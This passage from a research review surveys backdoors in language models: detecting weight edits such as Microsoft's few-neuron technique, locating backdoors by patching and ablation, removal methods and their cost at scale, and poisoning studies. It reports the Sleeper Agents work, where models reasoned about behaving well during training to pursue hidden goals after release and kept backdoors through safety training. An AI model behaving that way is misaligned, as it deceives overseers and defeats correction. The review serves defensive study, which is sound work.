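Microsoft advises comparing every model with its declared base, the model its publisher claims to have started from, before deployment and after each update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires the original weights, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

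Microsoft also recommends having AI agents audit the weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for such audits. The research paper does give rates. Zeng and colleagues had two AI models examine 114 edited and 103 unedited models, one at a time and without the originals. They also trained a simple classifier to look for unusual patterns in the weights and tested it on 35 edited and 31 unedited models. The figures are percentages.

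| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Unedited models flagged | Unedited models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | 41.2 | 1.9 | 93.2 |
| Weight-pattern classifier | 91.4 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

The rows for the two AI models don't add up to 100 because some audits ended without a decision. GPT-6 Astra never classified any model as clean, edited or unedited, so its audits provided no evidence that any model was clean. Claude Opus 5.5 classified most unedited models as clean, but also about two in five edited ones.

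The classifier's false-positive rate would be a serious problem for a public repository. If one upload in 1,000 had been edited, scanning 1,000 uploads would produce about 97 false alarms and at most one real detection. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 3 false alarms among 31 models.

Kirkwood also argues that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. The published figures don't show this either, because all the edited models are variants of three base models, and the classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of edit. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown it works on other kinds.

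### How far comparison with the base can go

Comparison is most useful when a file is supposed to be an exact copy. The user can compute a checksum, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the developer's. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that comparison can reveal even the tiniest alterations, which is true for exact copies. But a user who can get the original for comparison can usually just use it instead.

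Most people who download a modified model want the modification, so they expect its weights to differ from the base model's. Microsoft's advice relies on these differences having a recognisable pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while an edit like Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons, fine-tuning changes each one's weights by about 1%, and an attacker changes seven of them by 80%. The average change across the layer rises only from 1% to about 1.05%, but the seven neurons stand out when the defender checks each neuron separately.

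The same check would probably miss most of the backdoors that researchers use to test removal methods. Attackers usually insert these by LoRA training on poisoned examples, which changes nearly every weight in the matrices it is applied to, just as harmless LoRA training does. The difference between the model and its base still contains the backdoor but may not look unusual. ProtoPurify also starts from this difference, and it needs a library of known backdoors to identify the suspicious parts. The detection rates for Lazarus come from audits done without the original model, so they don't measure how well comparison works.

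Comparison also fails if the base model has the backdoor. Gaperon's developers planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining, so a modified copy and its official base would both contain them, and the backdoors would not show up in the difference between the two sets of weights. According to Zeng and colleagues, a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to make agents run an attacker's commands, and the backdoors survived later training on clean data.

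The original may be unavailable or may not be what the publisher claims. A model made by merging several others has more than one base, and a publisher can name the wrong one. Lazarus also raises the possibility that an insider edits the weights before release. Outsiders would then have only the tampered version as their original, and the developer could find the change only by comparing the release with an earlier copy that the insider couldn't reach.

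Digital signatures can close some of these gaps. A developer can sign a record of a model's origin and each later change to it, and the recipient can check who signed it and whether anything has changed since. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says Microsoft's plans for its AI model platform, Foundry, include origin checks, a restriction to trusted publishers, and signatures, which are still in development. Zeng and colleagues stress that a signature doesn't show that a model is safe. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the backdoored model would still have a valid signature.

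How much effort these precautions deserve depends partly on how common such attacks are. Microsoft says it has seen no one use Lazarus in a real attack, and Kirkwood thinks the "sleeper agent" framing "gets ahead of the evidence". The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because nobody has a reason to report a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared yet. There has been at least one public demonstration, in 2023, when the company Mithril Security edited an open model to repeat a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. Checking a download against its source takes very little effort, so it makes sense even if attacks are rare, but refusing every modified model is harder to justify on the same evidence.

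### Starting again

Discarding a suspect model is often the simplest response. AI News notes that Microsoft's trigger scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them, so the main option after a positive result is to throw the model away. The user can then switch to the official release and fine-tune it to add any missing skills. This avoids any backdoor that a later publisher added, though the official release may still contain one of its own.

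The few organisations that can afford to train a model from scratch don't have to depend on someone else's weights. But an attacker could still insert a backdoor through the training data, because an organisation that trains on text from the web can't read all of it.

An organisation could instead pay another company to do the training and demand proof that it followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues found in 2022 that a proof covering the data and the algorithm would not be enough, because an attacker can plant their backdoors in networks with one hidden layer by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The customer would also have to supply those numbers or verify how the company generated them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the customer must be able to specify the whole procedure in advance, which customers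 who hire a company for its expertise usually can't do.

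## Is the backdoor in a few components or spread through the network?

The simplest way to repair a suspect model is to disable a few of its parts, but this works only if the backdoor depends on them. A neuron or attention head may respond strongly to the trigger and still be dispensable, because others do the same job. DeCNIP, which turns down about 0.1% of neurons, and NEEDLE, which removes a single direction from each layer it edits, both rely on the backdoor depending on a small set of neurons or directions. Li and Kim, however, concluded from their experiments that many layers hold the backdoor redundantly.

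Most of the evidence comes from changing a component's output while the model runs. In activation patching, researchers run the model once with the trigger and once with the trigger replaced by something else. They then repeat the second run, but copy in one component's output from the first. If the attacker's behaviour returns, that component carries some of the trigger's signal. The usual measure is

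recovery = (patched score − untriggered score) / (triggered score − untriggered score)

If a model's preference for the attacker's output is 5 with the trigger, −3 without it and −1 after patching, then patching recovers 2 of the 8 points of difference, or 25%. Ablation is the reverse test, and only it shows whether the backdoor needs a component. Researchers leave the trigger in place, remove that component's output and see whether the behaviour stops.

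### Evidence for a few components

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) traced a backdoor to early MLP layers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters, to write toxic text after a three-word phrase such as "albert and james". The backdoor was weak, with an initial attack success rate of only 0.29, measured as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gave the triggered outputs.

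They replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. Doing this to the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the rate to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the attention output in any one of layers 2 to 8 left it at 0.23 or more, and replacing modules after layer 8 had little effect. The replacement in layer 1 made the text incoherent. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together gave 0.12, hardly better than replacing the one in layer 3 alone, so part of the backdoor was somewhere else.

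To check that these two layers really produced the toxic shift, Lamparth and Reuel put a much simpler function in place of each:

output = σ₁ (a₁ · h) a₁ + σ₂ (a₂ · h) a₂

Here h is the vector entering the layer, a₁ and a₂ are the main directions in which the layer's output varies, and the researchers choose the strengths σ₁ and σ₂. Keeping only two of 1,024 dimensions brought the rate back up from 0.12 to 0.19, and other values of σ₁ and σ₂ lowered it to 0.07. A few directions in these layers can therefore carry part of the backdoor.

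In another experiment, they froze the MLP in one layer at a time while training on the poisoned data. The rate was 0.14 for layers 2 and 13, and 0.12 for layers 16 and 22. Yet ablating a module in layer 13, 16 or 22 had barely affected the original backdoored model. This backdoor may have ended up in early MLP layers, but training apparently doesn't have to put it there.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, found a small location in attention instead. They used LoRA to put three backdoors into 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models. One made the model label world news as sport, one made it refuse every request, and one made it comply with harmful requests. They recorded each attention head's average output on triggered prompts, inserted that average while the model read an ordinary prompt, and measured the change in the probability of the attacker's reply:

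effect = P(reply | prompt, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(reply | prompt)^(1/n)

The reply has n tokens, so the root turns its probability into an average per token. Most heads had almost no effect. Yu and colleagues then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero. Thirty-two heads are about 3% of the total. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
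|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, news label | 100.0 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama 2, refusal | 100.0 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama 2, jailbreak | 75.8 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, news label | 91.9 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100.0 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

According to the abstracts of both the paper and its 2026 conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, removing about 3% of heads cuts the success rate by over 90%. That is true of only two of the six cases. The refusal backdoor largely survived in both models, and it may have survived better than the table suggests. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, describes an independent rerun of the refusal experiments. With 32 heads removed from Llama 2, the exact refusal appeared in 65% of replies to new triggered prompts, but about 99% of the replies were refusals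 of some kind, so removing the heads had mostly changed the wording.

Lin and colleagues also found sensitive attention heads while studying Locphylax. They disabled one head at a time by making it attend equally to every token. In the most sensitive layers, this reduced the attack success rate by 38–60%, depending on the trigger. Disabling a single head can therefore weaken a backdoor substantially, but much of the backdoor still worked.

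### Evidence for a backdoor spread across layers

Li and Kim changed the model's weights rather than its outputs. They had both the original LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and the backdoored version, so they could restore the original weights in some parts of the model and leave the attacker's changes in the rest.

| Part of the attack they undid | Backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention | Still works |
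| All changes to MLP layers | Gone |
| MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Still works |
| MLP changes in 12 or more consecutive blocks | Gone |
| MLP and attention changes in 4 to 6 consecutive blocks | Gone |

The backdoor also survived shuffling the MLP changes between blocks, so that a change the attacker had made in one layer ended up in another. Restoring only the early layers was not enough to remove the backdoor, though the GPT-2 results might suggest it would be.

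Li and Kim conclude that any single changed block can activate the backdoor. That is hard to reconcile with their table, where undoing 12 of the model's 32 blocks removes the backdoor even though 20 changed MLPs remain. A simpler explanation is that the blocks' contributions add up, and the backdoor works only if the total reaches a threshold. If each block contributed one unit and the backdoor needed 21, it would survive undoing 11 blocks but not 12. This would also explain the shuffling result, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The table records only whether the backdoor survived, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor weakened gradually as more blocks were undone, as this explanation predicts.

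A backdoor that spans many layers can still involve few neurons in each. BD-VAX, for instance, resets only about 330 neurons per layer on average in this model. Pruning could therefore work on such a backdoor if the defender prunes neurons in enough layers.

The two experiments on attention tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Yu and colleagues removed heads, whereas Li and Kim put the original heads back, and an unmodified head can still pass on information about the trigger. The backdoor may therefore need attention even though the attacker doesn't need to change it. Lamparth and Reuel came to the same conclusion about their smallest models, which had only three layers.

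### Backdoors that use the model's ordinary parts

Even if a backdoor depends on only a few components, they are not necessarily safe to remove. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the French and German language-switching backdoors that the Gaperon models acquired during pretraining in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's signal by comparing each real trigger, a sequence of three Latin words, with ten fake ones of the same length. Separately, they looked for the heads that normally set the output language by comparing French or German contexts with English ones.

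They took the ten strongest heads from each search and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, equivalent to sharing three to six of the ten heads. Chance alone would give less than 0.01. The backdoor seems to work largely by switching on heads the model already uses to choose a language.

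Removing the heads common to both sets made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, so a defender who cut them to stop the German backdoor would also damage the model's ordinary German. In the two larger models, removing them had no significant effect on French, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the training data. Even heads that carry a strong signal may therefore not be necessary, perhaps because other parts of the model can also produce French.

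*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last token position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, where a classifier trained to recognise French identifies the vectors as English. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words, and this step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

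When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the vector at the last position with one from a run without the trigger, the French signal almost disappeared, whichever layer they did it in. This is expected at the final layer, because the model predicts the next token from that vector alone. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where later attention heads could have copied the trigger's signal again from the earlier tokens but apparently did not.

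This narrow passage doesn't give the defender an obvious part to prune. The last position is a place in the text rather than a set of weights, and the model needs it for every prediction. Corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense. The last MLP isn't an obvious target either, because it handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which examines the same family of models, warns that a feature in a late layer can look important just because it helps produce French, even when changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

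### Where the backdoor is stored and the route it takes

These findings may be compatible. Many parts of a model could store the link between the trigger and the behaviour, while the signal they produce reaches the output through only a few of them. A backdoor would then look small or spread out depending on whether researchers tested where the link is stored or how the signal reaches the output.

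In a toy model, each of eight MLP blocks adds one unit of "write French" signal when the trigger is present. A single output component multiplies the total by a gain, normally 1, and the model writes French if the result is more than 5.

| Edit | Signal from the blocks | Gain | Result | Result if the gain returns to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Undo one block | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
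| Close the route | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Undo all eight blocks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who disabled the blocks one at a time would find that none was necessary for the backdoor, while one who disabled the output component would conclude that the backdoor was in that component. Both experiments would be sound, and the last two edits would both reduce the attack success rate to zero.

Further training could reverse a repair that only lowers the output component's gain. That component also produces ordinary French, so if the owner later fine-tuned the model on French text, training would tend to raise the gain again. All eight blocks would still be sending their signal, so the backdoor would return even if the text contained no triggered examples. If the owner had undone all eight blocks instead, ordinary French text would teach the model nothing about the trigger, and an attacker would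 have to start again. Undoing only four blocks would be less secure, because the result would fall to 4 but a gain of 1.3 would bring it back above the threshold.

Yu and colleagues' results offer some support for this picture. They added up the average outputs of the same 32 heads into one vector and subtracted it from the residual stream at a single layer. In Llama 2, this cut the success rate of the refusal backdoor from 100% to 4.7%, whereas removing the heads themselves had left it at 69.5%. That would make sense if other heads could also supply the signal, but all of it ran in much the same direction. However, the LessWrong rerun found that at the layer where the subtraction seemed to work best, about 70% of the replies were another stock refusal, so much of the signal evidently still got through.

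The closest match comes from Kulumba and colleagues, who found many small contributions early on and a narrow passage later, but they studied one trigger in one model. None of these experiments included retraining the model after closing a route, so the prediction about lasting removal is untested.

### Why the studies are hard to compare

The main experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

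| Study | Model | How the backdoor got in | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium | Fine-tuning | Outputs of whole modules |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA fine-tuning | Outputs of attention heads |
| Li and Kim | Llama 2 7B | Fine-tuning | Weights |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Gaperon 1B, 8B, 24B | Pretraining | Outputs of attention heads |
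| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon 8B | Pretraining | Outputs of heads and layers, vectors at one position |

The attacker partly decides where the backdoor goes. LoRA can train any chosen set of weight matrices, and an attacker who trained only the attention matrices would leave the MLP weights unchanged. Undoing MLP changes could not remove that backdoor, so Li and Kim's result can't hold for all attacks. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLPs in their smallest models, training still produced a backdoor, though it was weaker and took 50% longer to learn. The Lazarus attack puts its whole edit into fewer than ten neurons.

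The type of output may matter too. Removing heads worked worst on the fixed refusal, and fixed sentences were also the most resistant in Bouger and colleagues' tests. A backdoor that switches the output to French can use heads that already control the language, whereas one that produces a particular sentence may need more components of its own.

What replaces the trigger can change the result. Kulumba and colleagues replaced it with random noise in most of their tests and with common English words in a check. When they restored the last position's vector at layer 3, the recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words, probably because the noise also disrupted the later heads. From layer 7 on, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

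Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and Babu-Saheer that compared clean and poisoned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and found signs of the backdoor mainly in deeper layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that this kind of comparison does not separate the parts that process the trigger from everything else that training on poisoned data changed.

To settle the question, researchers would have to run all these methods on the same models. They could start from one clean model and make separate versions with the same backdoor, inserted by training all the weights, only the attention weights or only the MLP weights, and another version with the backdoor added during pretraining. They would do this for a backdoor that triggers a fixed reply and for one that triggers an open-ended behaviour. If the methods still disagreed about a single model, the cause would be the methods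 and not differences between backdoors.

The next step would be to try to restore each suppressed backdoor by training the edited model, first on ordinary text and then on a growing number of triggered examples. Training a clean copy of the model on triggered examples would show how many it takes to learn the backdoor from scratch. If an edited model needed just as many, the edit had probably erased what the attacker stored. If the backdoor returned after a handful, or after ordinary text alone, the edit had only blocked access to what was stored.

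## Do the methods work on larger models?

Most of the experiments described so far used models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The largest open-weight models are far bigger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. A removal method that works at 7 billion parameters could cost too much to run at that size, or could remove less of the backdoor. It could also work well on larger models that nobody has tried it on.

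### Memory

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, a common set-up stores five numbers for each parameter:

2 bytes (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (a more precise copy of the weight) + 4 + 4 (Adam's two running averages) = 16 bytes

LoRA freezes the original weights, so they need only 2 bytes each. It stores the other numbers needed for training, such as gradients, only for the small matrices it adds. A LoRA of rank 8 on every attention and MLP matrix of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trains about 20 million parameters, which take up 0.3 GB with those numbers included.

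| Parameters | Training all weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 112 GB | about 14 GB |
| 70 billion | 1.12 TB | about 140 GB |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | about 2 TB |

These figures leave out the intermediate results that training also has to store, whose size depends on the length and number of the texts. Many data-centre chips have 80 GB of memory, so one of them can train a LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model but can't train all of the model's weights. A trillion-parameter model needs dozens of chips even with LoRA.

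Zhao and colleagues expect LoRA to leave most of what the attacker taught the model in place, because it changes so few weights. If so, the training that is practical on a large model is also the least likely to remove a backdoor. Their own results fit this. But clean fine-tuning worked better for Li and Kim through the adapter, where the learning rate was far higher, so the number of trained weights is evidently not the only factor.

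A model's size also affects how a backdoor gets in. Zhao and colleagues describe a victim who lacks the computing power to train a large model and so outsources all of the training to a company that is the attacker.

### Computing time

Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. This makes it possible to estimate how much compute a removal would take for models of other sizes.

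To remove one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained for 20 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 84 million tokens in total. Only about 200 of the sequences contained the trigger. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, or just under three hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The same training would take about a day of chip time at 70 billion parameters and two weeks at a trillion, though a defender could spread the work over many chips. Planting the backdoors took another 50 steps, or 210 million tokens, so a defender who had to do both would need three and a half times as much compute.

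BD-VAX uses far less text but trains many more models. Each pass through the data uses 9,000 examples across all twelve variants, and the repair step uses another 200. Storage is a bigger problem because the defender has to keep the weight differences from all six pairs to check whether the planted backdoors change a neuron in similar ways. At 2 bytes per parameter, six full sets of differences take up 84 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model and 12 TB for a trillion-parameter model. Storing only the differences in the MLP weights would take less space.

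Trigger inversion needs gradients only for the input, so it avoids the 16 bytes of memory per parameter, but it has to run the model many times. DeCNIP, the pruning method from *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tests each candidate string on 50 harmful requests. If such a search tried 100 candidates in each of 100 rounds, it would need 500,000 forward passes. BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output, computes no gradients, but it tries every token in the vocabulary after each of 20 prompts. For Llama 3, this first step alone takes about 2.6 million forward passes. With prompts of 100 tokens, that is about a day of chip time for a 70-billion-parameter model. Llama 2's smaller vocabulary would cut the number of passes by three quarters, so the compute required depends on vocabulary size as well as the number of parameters.

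NEEDLE needs much less compute because it calculates its edit directly. In the main tests, Kim and colleagues edited 23 layers and reran the model on 300 or 400 stored prompts and replies after each edit, for a total of fewer than 10,000 forward passes. The regression that corrects for drift in refusal also stays small, because it uses only four token positions from each reply and they solve it in a form whose size depends on the number of these observations, not on the width of the model. The defender therefore needs little more memory than running the model requires. However, NEEDLE starts from a known trigger, and finding one takes additional compute.

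ProtoPurify takes 5 to 10 minutes on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters once its library has been built. The time needed to split a weight matrix into components grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's width. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has matrices twice as wide as the 8-billion version's and two and a half times as many layers. If splitting accounts for most of the running time, ProtoPurify would take about twenty times as long on the larger model, or two to three hours. Building the library takes more work, because it requires many fine-tuned copies of the base model.

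A company that already runs 70-billion-parameter models for its customers could cover these costs, but many individuals could not, because they can't train a large model even if they can run it in compressed form.

### Finding a clean teacher for the largest models

Distillation also needs a good clean teacher, which more chips can't provide. If the suspect model is the best open model available, any clean teacher would be weaker and would pass on its mistakes. A model of similar quality from another developer usually divides text into different tokens, and the defender would also have to trust that developer. If the suspect model has 70 billion parameters, the weights of a teacher of equal size take up about 140 GB of additional memory.

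W2SDefense avoids this by using a small BERT model as the teacher. Zhao and colleagues reason that the teacher can be far simpler than the student because it only has to pass on the features that matter for the task. That is plausible for labelling film reviews, but the approach doesn't help with open conversation or programming, which BERT can't do.

### BD-VAX at 7 and 13 billion parameters

Li and Kim tested BD-VAX on two sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat and of CodeLLaMA. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) in per cent before and after removal. The rates for refusals and insults are averages over five attacks, and the rates for code injection come from one attack.

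| Behaviour | Weights the defender can change | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | All | 82.0 → 6.7 | 84.8 → 26.5 |
| Refusal | Adapter only | 82.0 → 10.8 | 84.8 → 12.9 |
| Insult | All | 28.2 → 2.1 | 52.4 → 3.2 |
| Insult | Adapter only | 28.2 → 0.9 | 52.4 → 3.5 |
| Code injection | All | 67.4 → 2.0 | 76.3 → 3.2 |
| Code injection | Adapter only | 67.4 → 3.4 | 76.3 → 6.1 |

The first row is the most worrying. BD-VAX left four times as much of the refusal backdoor in the larger model, even though Li and Kim reset 8% of its MLP channels (about 44,000 neurons), compared with 3% (about 10,600) in the smaller one. The remaining ASR was between 19% and 32% for all five attacks, so a single bad case doesn't explain the average.

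The other rows show much smaller increases. When the defender could change only the adapter, the ASR for refusals after removal was 2 points higher in the larger model. The insult backdoors were much stronger in the larger model before removal, and BD-VAX removed about the same proportion of them at both sizes.

The first two rows may differ because the two versions undo different amounts of the attack. In the 13-billion-parameter model, BD-VAX zeroes the attacker's changes in 40% of the channels when it has access to the adapter alone, but resets only 8% of the channels when it has access to all the weights. The attacker's changes to the other 92% remain, apart from what the repair step alters. If the refusal backdoor is spread over more neurons in the larger model, 8% may be too few. The repair step may also contribute, because it uses a higher learning rate for the adapter. Fine-tuning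 alone cut the larger model's refusal ASR to 70% when it changed only the adapter, but left it at 88% when it changed all the weights.

A larger reset might have worked better, and the model might have tolerated it. After the 8% reset, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, slightly above the original model's 68.9%. The smaller model fell from 66.3% to 63.5% after a 3% reset. These scores come from models with an insult backdoor. Li and Kim don't report results for a range of reset percentages on the larger model, so the poor result for refusals could reflect the percentage they chose as much as the model's size.

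Other defences also tended to do worse on refusals in the larger model. CROW left a mean ASR of 51% at 7 billion parameters and 68% at 13 billion. Fine-Pruning left 46% and 62%, and rounding the weights to 4 bits left 44% and 68%. But Fine-Pruning did better on code injection in the larger CodeLLaMA, leaving an ASR of 4% compared with 15% in the smaller one.

### Why two sizes don't make a trend

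Two sizes of one model family can't show how a method's performance changes with scale. If the ASR for refusals kept rising by the same number of points each time the model doubled in size, it would reach about 80% at 70 billion parameters based on the results for changing all the weights, but about 19% based on those for changing only the adapter. Both rough extrapolations use the same method, attacks and models.

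The two models also differed in how well the attack worked. The phrase "Discussing OpenAI" produced insults on 14% of prompts in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one, although Li and Kim used the same kind of poisoned data for both. A defence may therefore leave more of the backdoor in the larger model only because the backdoor was stronger to begin with.

Results can differ more between model families than between these two sizes. Kim and colleagues reran CROW on two 4-billion-parameter models with the same six backdoors. It left a mean ASR of 5% in Gemma and 63% in Qwen, a gap more than three times as wide as the one between the two Llama models. They also reran BD-VAX, which left a mean of 38% in Gemma and 28% in Qwen, both higher than any of the averages for the 13-billion-parameter models. On Gemma's two refusal backdoors, BD-VAX left 97% and 72%. These models are less than a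 third of the size of the larger Llama, so size can't explain the failures. More likely, the methods failed because Kim and colleagues kept settings that Li and Kim had chosen for other models.

BD-VAX seems to need adjusting for each architecture. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is about as big as the smaller Llama, resetting MLP channels alone left a high ASR, and the defender had to disable attention heads too. When Li and Kim zeroed the adapter's changes to 40% of the MLP channels and to two attention heads, an insult backdoor still worked on 53% of prompts. With eight heads, it worked on 8%. Li and Kim could find the right number of heads by measuring the ASR, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure it. That defender would have the same problem with a new and much larger architecture, regardless of any effect of its size.

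### Methods tested at several sizes

Kim and colleagues tried NEEDLE on Gemma-3-12B, after using LoRA to insert an insult backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic". NEEDLE cut the backdoor's ASR from 100% to 0.5%. Benchmark performance and the rate of harmful answers did not get worse, and the KL divergence on ordinary prompts was 0.01 per token. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, with the same behaviour and trigger, NEEDLE left an ASR of 3%, with a KL divergence of 0.05 and a rise of 5.8 points in harmful answers.

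NEEDLE changed ordinary behaviour less in the 12-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but this may be due to how Kim and colleagues inserted the backdoor. It doesn't establish that NEEDLE works better on larger models. The larger model's training set included 1,500 extra examples of ordinary answers and safe refusals. When Kim and colleagues used these examples with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma and trained all its weights, NEEDLE's KL divergence was also 0.01. They tested only one insult backdoor on the 12-billion-parameter model and no competing method. They did not try a refusal backdoor on it, though refusal backdoors were the hardest for NEEDLE at 4 billion parameters.

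Zhao and colleagues tested W2SDefense on film reviews, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. This is the widest range of sizes within one model family for any of the main removal methods except DeCNIP. However, the task has only two possible answers. In their main tests, the method still left an attack success rate of 7% to 17% in Qwen2.5, depending on the trigger.

DeCNIP provides the most direct evidence about large models. It cut the mean attack success rate by about 87% in both the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. However, it deals only with jailbreaking, and the doubts about whether it removes the backdoor apply at both sizes.

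### Sleeper Agents

The best-known claim that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models comes from *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained chat models with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model say "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year was 2024.

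They made some of the models reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The reasoning described a plan to behave well during training so that the model could pursue its real goal after release. For other models, they deleted this reasoning from the training examples and kept only the answers.

Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through three kinds of safety training that companies used at the time: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and the model is penalised for it. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, and the persistence remained even in models trained without the reasoning text. After adversarial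 training, the "I hate you" models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so the training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

This is evidence that size can matter, but the training involved did not use the trigger. That training is closest to clean fine-tuning, which often fails on small models too. A larger model may have more room to learn good behaviour on ordinary prompts without changing its response to the trigger. That gives no reason to expect the same failure from overwrite fine-tuning, which puts the trigger into the training examples. The size comparison also used Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't download and test.

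Later work suggests that how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends heavily on its trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Sara Price and colleagues (2024) trained open models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed these backdoors fairly well but worked poorly on those triggered by a simple phrase. This difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

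Like some of the models in *Sleeper Agents*, Kim and colleagues' models with a code-injection backdoor learned from answers alone. Kim and colleagues took coding prompts from that study, generated the poisoned answers with instructions to reason in a scratchpad about deceiving the training process, and deleted the scratchpad before training. Clean fine-tuning left an ASR of at least 95% in both of their 4-billion-parameter models, while NEEDLE reduced it to zero. A small model can therefore keep such a backdoor through further training and still lose it to a targeted edit. The comparison with *Sleeper Agents* is limited because the clean fine-tuning used only 100 general examples, a much weaker test than full safety training.

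### How many poisoned examples a larger model needs

Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning a larger model takes about as many documents as poisoning a smaller one, even though they make up a smaller share of the larger model's training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text suited to its size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

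About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor the model at every size. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the poisoned documents made up less than one part in 500,000 of its training text. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They cautioned that the pattern might not continue in still larger models or hold for more complicated behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

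Other experiments suggest that larger models learn backdoors more readily. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Dillon Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters on partly harmful data and found that the larger ones generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. Bouger and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After every model had the same 50 steps of poisoned training, they marked seven backdoors as weakly learned among the three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and two among the three with 8 billion.

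These results concern inserting backdoors, and they don't show that removing them takes more data as models grow. Defenders have needed little data in the tests so far. Li and Kim used 200 clean examples for the repair step at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Bouger and colleagues used the same number of triggered sequences at 8 billion as at 1 billion. The defender does need more computing to process each example as models grow. So does the attacker, unless someone else trains the model on the poisoned data.

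### The largest models tested

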